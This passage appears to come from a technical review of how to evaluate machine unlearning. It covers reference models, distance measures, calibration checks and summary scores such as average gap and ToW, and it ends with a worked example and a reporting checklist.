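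Evaluators who have a retain-only model don't always use it to measure utility. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which brings TOFU and two other benchmarks into one software framework, compares unlearned models with the retain-only model to score privacy but not utility. Its utility score combines a check for gibberish with nine measures of answer quality on retained authors, real authors and general facts. *OpenUnlearning* divides the result by the original model's, so the original model always scores 1.00. The retain-only model scores 0.99. Among the unlearning methods, SimNPO scores 1.00, NPO 0.99 and RMU 0.61. This score detects RMU's damage, but it can't show whether SimNPO answers retained questions as the retain-only model would.

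Existing models could give a rough estimate of the seed-to-seed distance. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models, including 30 that were never trained on the forgotten facts. The distances between these 30 would probably overstate the seed-to-seed distance, because the models differ in learning rate, length of training and some of their training data.

### Training small models on filtered data

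Another substitute is to repeat pretraining at a size that a research group can afford. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text. At each size, they trained one model on all the text and another on a filtered version that left out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then applied RMU to the model trained on the filtered text. RMU pushes a model's internal features on unwanted text towards a random vector. Glarou and Jaggi's own method starts from the same filtered data and regularly interrupts pretraining with a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

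They measure utility by loss on held-out general text and on the correct answers to questions about biology, the retained subject closest to medicine. The table gives the increase in loss over the unfiltered model for the largest model size.

| Model | Loss on general text | Loss on biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtered, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtered, with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.59 |

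Filtering out the documents raises the model's loss on biology by 0.44 on its own. RMU's loss is 1.13 higher than the unfiltered model's and 0.69 higher than that of the filtered model, which corresponds to the retrained model here. An operator who wants to know what users will notice needs the 1.13 figure, which includes the effect of removing the documents, while the 0.69 figure isolates the effect of the edit. Both are differences in label loss, so improvements on some questions can cancel declines on others.

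Results from small models may not hold for large ones. By the same calculation, RMU raised the filtered model's biology loss by 0.47 at 113 million parameters and by 0.69 at 1.03 billion. These figures have no error bars, but they give no reason to assume that damage stays constant with size.

*Hubble* (2025) provides larger pairs of models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on similar text with inserted passages, biographies and test questions. The first model was pretrained without the insertions, so it can serve as the reference for unlearning them. Such a reference exists only for the data that the researchers chose to insert, so it can be used to test an unlearning method but not to check whether a real person's deletion request has been met.

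The pairs also show that unwanted data can lower a model's ability. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, models trained on some of the test questions did worse on the other questions than models trained on none. A successful edit could therefore make the model better than the original.

### Measuring the distance from the original model

The easiest substitute for the retrained model is the original model, which every operator already has. The formula stays the same, with the original model's probabilities as $p_t$. A small value on retained text shows that the edit changed little there. This is useful when the text is unrelated to the forget set and retraining would have changed little too.

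A method that does nothing gets the best possible score, zero, when utility is measured by KL divergence from the original model. Many methods also train on this divergence. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) adds it, computed on retained text, to its training loss and describes this as the standard choice for language models. If an evaluator then reports the same divergence on similar text, the score mostly reflects how heavily the method weighted that term.

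Using the original model as the reference can also penalise a correct result. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* notes, in discussing forgetting, that even a perfectly edited model would still differ from the original, partly because many methods continue training on retained data.

How much the substitution could matter depends on how far the original model is from the retrained one. KL divergence gives no simple limit, but total variation does, because it obeys the triangle inequality:

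$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{retrained}, \text{unlearned}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{retrained}, \text{original}) + \mathrm{TV}(\text{original}, \text{unlearned}).$$

If the unlearned model is 0.02 from the original, and experiments with small models suggest that retraining moves a model by 0.10, the unlearned model is between 0.08 and 0.12 from the retrained one. This estimate depends mostly on the 0.10 figure, which nobody measured on the large model.

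When the forget set is a small share of the data, even a genuine retrained reference barely penalises doing nothing. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes the training data as a mixture $p = (1-\gamma)\,p_r + \gamma\,p_f$, where $p_r$ is the distribution of retained samples, $p_f$ that of forgotten ones and $\gamma$ the forgotten share. A model that learned this mixture perfectly gives every retained sample at least $1-\gamma$ times its probability under $p_r$, so

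$$\mathrm{KL}(p_r \parallel p) \le -\ln(1-\gamma).$$

When 1% of the training data is to be forgotten, the unedited model's distance from the retrained model is at most 0.010 nats per whole sample, not per token. This small limit is appropriate for a measure of utility because the unedited model has lost no utility. *Temper-Then-Tilt* measures errors on forgotten data separately.

### A test on 234 vision-language models

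In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) compared several distances from a retain-only reference on the same set of unlearned models. They used three LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench and ScienceQA. For each combination of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned an original model on 1,000 questions and a reference on the 900 to be retained. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network fixed. Six unlearning methods at three learning rates, mostly with three seeds, gave 234 unlearned models. They excluded one combination because the original model had not memorised the forget set well enough.

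They score each unlearned model by how far its accuracies are from the reference's:

$$D = |\mathrm{FA} - \mathrm{FA}^*| + |\mathrm{RA} - \mathrm{RA}^*|,$$

where FA and RA are accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, and the asterisk marks the reference. The original LLaVA model on MMBench answers 99% of the forgotten and 95% of the retained questions correctly, and the reference 81% and 96%, so the original's $D$ is 0.19.

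Retain accuracy fell below 70% in 64 of the models. For the other 170, which Khan and colleagues call healthy, the table shows how many ended up closer to the reference than the original model was. It also gives the rank correlation between $D$ and the other two distances, pooled over the five combinations.

| Distance from the reference | Healthy models closer than the original | Correlation with $D$, all models | Correlation with $D$, healthy models |
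|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap $D$ | 132 of 170 | | |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 65 of 170 | +0.36 | −0.19 |
| Distance between activations | 11 of 170 | +0.58 | −0.07 |

Most of the healthy models moved towards the reference's accuracies, while 159 moved away from it in their activations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference's outputs fell for 49 of 85 models on ScienceQA but for only 16 of 85 on MMBench. Over all 234 models, a larger divergence tended to accompany a larger accuracy gap, although the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 across combinations. Among healthy models this relationship disappeared. The divergence could help tell a collapsed model from a working one, but not rank the working ones by $D$.

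Khan and colleagues computed both the divergence and the activation distance on the forgotten questions, so these results concern forgetting. Their closest measurement to utility is how often each unlearned model chose the same answer as the reference on test questions that no model had trained on, which is one minus the top-1 disagreement. Models with lower forget accuracy agreed with the reference less often. The correlation between forget accuracy and agreement was 0.91 to 0.95 in every combination and 0.68 to 0.89 among healthy models. Even edits that brought forget accuracy closer to the reference's tended to move the answers to unrelated questions further from the reference's.

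One weakness of the comparison with the original model is that each combination has only one reference, which shares its random seed and pretrained weights with the original. That may put the original unusually close to the reference, so that almost any further training would move a model away. A second reference with another seed would show whether 159 of 170 is remarkable. Each question also needs only a one-letter answer, so the study doesn't measure how differences compound over longer answers.

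The study also found that duplicate questions can undermine the reference model. MMBench repeats each question about 3.7 times with the options in different orders. After a random split, about half of the forgotten questions have a copy in the retain set, so a model trained on that set is no longer a valid reference for forgetting them. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates before training.

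### When the order of training matters

Language models usually train in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves that, in a simple setting, a method that uses only gradients from the forget set can't reach the retrained model for every order of those stages without knowing which order was used.

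The setting is linear regression with more weights than training examples. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other on B and then A. Each stage minimises

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

which fits the new data while keeping the weights $\theta$ near their values from the previous stage. Both models then take identical gradient ascent steps of size $\eta$ on a forget set with $k$ inputs $X_U$ and targets $y_U$. Each step adds $\frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top (X_U\theta - y_U)$ to the weights. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the targets, so after $t$ steps the difference between their weights is

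$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\, \Delta\theta_0, \qquad M = \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U.$$

Every step stretches the part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forgotten inputs and leaves the rest alone. Let $d_t$ be the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs, with $m \ge k$. The theorem states that from some step $t_0$ onwards,

$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2\, \|P\,\Delta\theta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

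Here $P$ keeps only the directions of the forgotten inputs, $\sigma$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions, and $\rho$ is the average stretch per step along the initial difference. All of these quantities are positive with probability one when the data come from continuous distributions. Two models that learned the same data in different orders move apart exponentially when they take the same unlearning steps. With $\rho = 0.01$, for example, 100 steps raise the lower bound about sevenfold.

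If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they could be at most $4\varepsilon$ from each other. If the lower bound on the distance between them exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one must be more than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained model.

The result is limited because gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point. Both models' predictions eventually diverge to infinity, so part of the growing gap between them reflects both models breaking down. The argument also assumes that the same retrained model serves as the reference for both orders. An evaluator who retrains with the stages in their original order gets a different reference for each model, and the theorem doesn't rule out that each model could reach its own reference.

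The experiments test whether the order of training stages matters before models break down. They used five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each fine-tuned in four stages: following instructions, answering questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other stages kept their order. Each model then unlearned the refusals.

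After gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy varied across the four orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 28 for Qwen2.5 14B, but by 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these figures come from a single run per order, so some of the spread could be due to chance. In the repeated runs described earlier, a small Qwen model still followed different paths under different orders.

Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last, and abilities were often better preserved when it was slower. A small distance on retained text may therefore mean only that little unlearning has happened yet. Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting, rather than after the same number of steps, makes this less likely.

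The theorem and experiments cover only methods that use the forget set alone. They exclude methods that also train on retained data, prepare for deletion during the original training, or obtain formal guarantees through stronger assumptions or more access. Whether NPO and SimNPO are covered depends on the version. The versions in these experiments use only the forget set. The impossibility result does not apply to the versions in *OpenUnlearning*, because they add a loss on retained data.

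## Checks to run alongside and how to reach a verdict

A model can be a small distance from the retrained one and still have lost accuracy or become useless on a whole class, so judging utility requires other measurements. The five below are listed in the order to run them and use the outputs already saved for the distance, on test images from the retained classes. Here $a_p$ and $a_q$ are the accuracies of the retrained and unlearned models, and a second subscript $c$ restricts them to class $c$.

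| Check | Formula | Extra cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retain accuracy on test data | $a_q - a_p$ | Labels | Lost answers that lower confidence has masked in the distance |
| 2. Top-1 disagreement | $\frac1N \sum_n \mathbf{1}[\arg\max p(x_n) \neq \arg\max q(x_n)]$ | None | Changed answers that cancel out in accuracy |
| 3. Worst-class loss | $\max_c\,(a_{p,c} - a_{q,c})$ | Labels, and enough images per class | One ruined class |
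| 4. Calibration error | $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \lvert a_b - \bar c_b \rvert$ | Labels | Confidence that no longer matches accuracy |
| 5. Distance after fitting temperatures | $\frac1N \sum_n \mathrm{KL}(p_{T_p}(x_n) \parallel q_{T_q}(x_n))$ | A second set of labelled images | A low distance that comes only from lower confidence |

Each result needs the same measurement between two retrained models beside it, for the same reason that the distance does.

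When the unlearned and retrained models are compared on retain accuracy, both classify the same images, so only the images that exactly one of them gets right add noise to the gap. If those make up a share $V$ of $N$ images, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{V/N}$. With $V$ at 8% and $N$ at 10,000, the standard error is 0.28 percentage points, so a loss of one point is unlikely to be due to chance.

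**Top-1 disagreement** is the share of inputs on which the unlearned and retrained models give different top answers. Andreou and colleagues report the share of matching answers as "completeness". If the cross-entropy distance is well above the distance between two models retrained with different seeds, but top-1 disagreement is no higher than between those two, unlearning has mostly changed the model's confidence, not its top answers.

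**Worst-class loss** needs the most data of these checks. If each class has 100 test images and the two models differ in correctness on a fifth of them, the standard error for one class is 4.5 points, and the worst of 100 classes would fall by about 11 points by chance alone.

The same precaution applies to deletion requests. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) removed five CIFAR-10 classes from a vision transformer, one class per request. With the method SSD, retain accuracy averaged 78.89% over the five requests, but that mean describes none of the five networks. One request left the network at 9.57%, which is about chance level, so the other four must have averaged about 96%.

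**Calibration error** is the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy $a_b$ and its average confidence $\bar c_b$ across bins of test images, where each bin $b$ is weighted by its number of images $n_b$. Images are binned by the model's confidence in its top answer. A model that is right 90% of the time has an error of 0.10 whether its confidence is always 80% or always 100%, so it helps to also report the signed difference, average confidence minus accuracy. A negative value that the retrained model doesn't share is a sign of hedging.

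Retained and forgotten classes need separate values. *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (2026) reports them separately and finds that its unlearning method keeps error low on retained classes but raises it substantially on forgotten ones. A pooled figure would have made the model look unreliable on the retained classes too.

**Distance after fitting temperatures.** This is the distance recomputed after dividing each model's scores by a single temperature, the one that gives that model the lowest label loss on labelled images outside the test set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) used 400 examples to fit temperatures of 1.6 and 1.3 to two language models, and another 200 to measure calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.144 to 0.062 for one model and only from 0.077 to 0.075 for the other.

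In the earlier hedging example, two unlearned models gave the same answers, but one had a top probability of 0.999 and a distance of 0.46 nats, and the other had 0.95 and 0.31. If both are right on 90% of the images and the retrained model on 93%, fitting brings the top probability to 0.90 for the unlearned models and 0.93 for the retrained one. Both unlearned models then have a distance of 0.21 nats, so the less confident one no longer has an advantage.

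This value is a diagnostic and should not replace the raw distance, for the reasons given earlier. A single temperature also can't correct a model that has lost confidence in only some classes.

### The summary scores that papers use

Most papers on image classifiers condense their results into one number. The commonest is the average gap, mentioned earlier in connection with *LoTUS*. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as the metric that recent work uses. Its formula is

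$$\text{Avg Gap} = \tfrac14\big(\lvert\Delta_{\text{attack}}\rvert + \lvert\Delta_{\text{forget}}\rvert + \lvert\Delta_{\text{retain}}\rvert + \lvert\Delta_{\text{test}}\rvert\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is a difference in accuracy from the retrained model. The ingredients vary. Kim and colleagues leave out the attack and use training and test accuracy on forgotten and on retained classes. The similar term "accuracy gap" can mean something else again, namely the difference between one model's accuracies on the retain set and the forget set, as *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) explains.

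The "tug-of-war" score, or ToW, comes from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* and multiplies instead of averaging:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \lvert\Delta_{\text{forget}}\rvert)(1 - \lvert\Delta_{\text{retain}}\rvert)(1 - \lvert\Delta_{\text{test}}\rvert).$$

A perfect match scores 1, and one very large gap pulls the whole product down. The table gives both scores for two methods that *LoTUS* tested on a ResNet-18 after removing a random tenth of Tiny ImageNet. The ToW values are calculated from the published gaps.

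| Gap to the retrained model | SCRUB | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Retain accuracy (training images) | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Test accuracy | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Membership attack | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Average gap | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| ToW | 0.57 | 0.39 |

SCRUB and Bad Teacher have nearly equal average gaps, although SCRUB preserved the network's utility and forgot almost nothing, while Bad Teacher lost 23 points of test accuracy. The average gap is therefore not a reliable measure of utility here, and it can even favour the more damaged model. In Kim and colleagues' test with 100 forgotten ImageNet classes, SCRUB has a better average gap than fine-tuning (5.2 against 6.1 points), though SCRUB lost 9.9 points on retained test images and fine-tuning lost none.

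ToW separates the two methods in the table, but it doesn't always do so. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods, divides three of each unlearned model's accuracies by the retrained model's and adds up how far each ratio is from 1. Two methods, MSG and RNI, both score 0.08. MSG matches the retrained model's test accuracy of 0.76, but its accuracy on forgotten images is too high (0.80 against 0.75). RNI matches the retrained model on forgotten images, but its test accuracy is three points lower. ToW, calculated from the same figures, is 0.95 for MSG and 0.93 for RNI.

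Papers still use ToW, but they vary it in ways that make their values hard to compare. *LoReUn* (2025) reports it as a percentage. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) adds a version that replaces forget accuracy with a membership attack. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) drops the absolute value from the test term, so a model two points more accurate than the retrained one gets a factor of 1.02, which can offset a lower factor from another term.

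A membership attack's score can fall without any unlearning, which weakens any metric that includes it. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) cut the attack's score from 0.91 to 0.02 by retraining only the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network with a calibration loss, without trying to unlearn anything. Making predictions less confident can therefore improve the average gap as well as the distance.

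Muizz and colleagues use a simpler measure, the sum of the gaps in retain and forget accuracy on test images. They tested it on a mask that sets the forgotten class's score to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The mask gave sums of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, while the best of the three real methods scored 0.08, 0.24 and 0.38. These small sums fairly reflect the masked network's utility, because the mask hardly affects the other classes, but they are little evidence of forgetting. Muizz and colleagues therefore take a small sum to mean only that the network no longer predicts the class.

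### Scores that need no retrained model

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, made an early attempt to do without retraining. Their zero retrain forgetting score (ZRF) compares the unlearned model with an untrained network $u$ on the $n_f$ forgotten images:

$$\text{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_i \mathrm{JS}\big(q(x_i), u(x_i)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score near 1 means that the model's outputs on these images are close to random. Chundawat and colleagues warn against aiming for 1. The ideal is whatever the retrained model would score, because a model that has never seen photographs of Boeing aircraft should still recognise most of them as aeroplanes. They suggest using the score on test images as an estimate of this ideal. However, *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024)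 treats scores near 1 as a sign of effective forgetting.

*LoTUS* proposed a successor in 2025, the retrain-free Jensen–Shannon divergence (RF-JSD). It replaces the missing retrained model with the original model's behaviour on images that it never trained on:

$$\text{RF-JSD} = \frac1K \sum_{c=1}^{K} \mathrm{JS}\big(\bar q_c^{\,\text{forget}},\, \bar o_c^{\,\text{unseen}}\big).$$

Here $\bar q_c^{\,\text{forget}}$ is the unlearned model's average output over forgotten images of class $c$, and $\bar o_c^{\,\text{unseen}}$ is the original model's average output over unseen images of that class. The measure's ideal value is always zero. Across ten combinations of network, dataset and forget set, the measure's correlation with the divergence from a real retrained model was between 0.84 and 0.99.

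However, averaging before comparing can hide large differences between the models' predictions. Suppose the original model gives two classes equal probability on every unseen image, while the unlearned model gives all its probability to one class on half of the forgotten images and to the other class on the rest. The averages are identical, so RF-JSD is zero. The score also makes sense only for random removal. In class removal, the original model still recognises unseen images of the removed class, so a model that had forgotten nothing would score almost perfectly.

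Neither score measures utility, since both are computed only on forgotten data. For example, a network that assigns equal probability to every class on every image has a ZRF close to 1. The same limitation applies to the more recent method in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, which tests for remaining statistical dependence on the forgotten data. An evaluator without a retrained model can still run the accuracy, per-class and calibration checks against the original model, though that reference has the drawbacks described earlier.

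### Choosing settings by the reported score

If the distance used to choose an unlearning method's settings is also the one reported, the reported value will tend to be too low. If ten settings are equally good and their measured distances vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the smallest will be about 0.03 nats below the true value on average. With 100 settings, the bias is 0.05 nats.

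Muizz and colleagues searched 100 configurations of their own method and 90 of each competing method on ResNet-18, and chose those with the smallest gap on the test images, which they list as a limitation. They also tried a selection rule that needs no retrained model, which gave the same configuration in eight of nine cases. This suggests that the choice was sound, even if the reported values are slightly too favorable.

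Using the separate images recommended earlier removes this bias. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), for example, sets aside 15% of its evaluation data for choosing settings and reports results on the other 85%. But tuning on separate images would still favour settings that make the model hedge, because hedging lowers the distance on any images. Choosing settings by a different measure is safer. Dorna and colleagues keep every score that uses the retain-only model out of their tuning, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) selects all settings by one rule that does not use a retrained model.

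Almudévar and Ortega measured how Test CE changes with $\beta$, the weight of the forgetting term, and with the number of hidden layers in the inserted network. They cite this analysis in support of their architecture, so Test CE helped justify the design as well as measure the results. But they also print maps of retain and forget accuracy for the same settings. On Tiny ImageNet, with access to retained images, a $\beta$ of 0.0001 leaves forget accuracy at around 45%. At 0.1, retain accuracy falls below 1% with one or two hidden layers. The accuracy maps alone would have ruled out both ends of the range, which makes their middle value of 0.001 easier to trust.

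Unequal tuning can matter more than any of this. *LoTUS* tuned one setting of its own method to minimise the average gap (without using the test set) but took the settings for competing methods from their original papers. Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve the problem. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared two methods, KL Min and RMU, on a vision-language model under identical configurations, and the shared protocol supported opposite conclusions about which was better. Each method needs its own search for settings, and the searches should be similar in size.

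### Methods trained on something close to the score

The earlier warning about methods that train on the divergence from the original model also applies to methods that use other stand-ins for the retrained model. If a stand-in's outputs $s$ resemble $p$, a method that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(s \parallel q)$ should also reduce the reported distance $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$.

ZRF is the clearest case because it measures how similar a model is to an untrained network on the forgotten images, and Bad Teacher, which comes from the same paper, copies an untrained network on those images. When a ResNet-18 had to forget rockets, the original model scored 0.87, the retrained model 0.93 and Bad Teacher 0.99, so Bad Teacher overshot by the paper's own standard. *LoTUS* similarly adjusts its network until accuracy on the forget set matches the original model's accuracy on unseen images, which is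 close to what RF-JSD compares. It has the best RF-JSD on ImageNet, at 1.11 (in units of $10^{-4}$) against 1.22 for the unedited model.

A low distance obtained this way still reflects real similarity, and on retained inputs it may be what an operator wants, but it is no longer independent evidence. Accuracy and worst-class loss count for more with such methods, because their training did not target either directly.

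### A verdict on three models

In an invented example, a network has 100 retained classes with 1,000 test images each. Five retrained models average 74.0% accuracy, and their seed-to-seed distance is 1.00 nats, with individual pairs between 0.92 and 1.08. Before seeing any results, the operator decides to accept an accuracy loss of up to one point overall and ten points in any one class.

| Model | Distance | Retain accuracy (test) | Worst-class loss | Distance after fitting temperatures |
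|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 1.00 | 74.0% | 4 points | 0.60 |
| A | 0.85 | 73.4% | 60 points | 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 68.0% | 11 points | 0.78 |
| C | 1.05 | 73.8% | 5 points | 0.62 |

By distance alone, B is best and C is worst. B fails the first check because it has lost six points of accuracy. Its low distance came from lower confidence, and after temperature fitting B is the furthest from the retrained model.

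Model A passes on accuracy but fails the worst-class check because it loses 60 points in one of 100 classes. That loss accounts for the entire 0.6-point gap in overall accuracy, and averaging dilutes the damage in the distance too. If the ruined class averages 5.8 nats and the other 99 average 0.80, the total is $0.01 \times 5.8 + 0.99 \times 0.80 = 0.85$. Slightly lower confidence on the other 99 classes reduces the distance by more than the ruined class increases it.

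Model C's accuracy is 0.2 points below that of the retrained models, and no class has lost more than five points, which is about as much as a change of seed can cause. Its distance of 1.05 is the largest of the three, but it is within the range of the retrained pairs, so it is not evidence of damage. As explained earlier, scores below 1.00 do not count in favor of A and B. If C's disagreement and calibration error are also within the retrained models' range, C passes on utility, but a separate test is needed to show whether it has forgotten anything.

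A distance of 1.60 would have changed the verdict on C even with the same accuracy. The probabilities would have shifted by more than a new seed explains, and the operator would have needed the calibration error and the refitted distance to find out whether users would notice.

### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes a distance should give at least the following:

- **Direction.** The formula, which model comes first, the temperature, and any floor on probabilities.
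- **Inputs.** Which images, how many, whether they include forgotten classes, and whether they also served to choose settings.
- **Number of retrained models.** One is common and too few to give a seed-to-seed distance. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses ten in its main CIFAR-10 experiments, as a reference distribution for judging unlearned models.
- **Baselines.** The seed-to-seed distance and the original model's distance, on the same inputs.
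- **Spread.** The standard deviation over training seeds, to enough decimal places to be useful, and the worst run.

A short report for model C, with invented values for the remaining items, could read: "We measured KL(retrained ‖ unlearned) at temperature 1, with no floor, on 100,000 test images from the 100 retained classes. None of the images were used for tuning. The mean over five training seeds was 1.05 nats (standard deviation 0.03, worst run 1.09). We used five retrained models, and the seed-to-seed distance was 1.00 (pairs ranged from 0.92 to 1.08). The original model's distance was 1.21. Retain accuracy was 73.8% against 74.0%, and the worst class lost 5 points."
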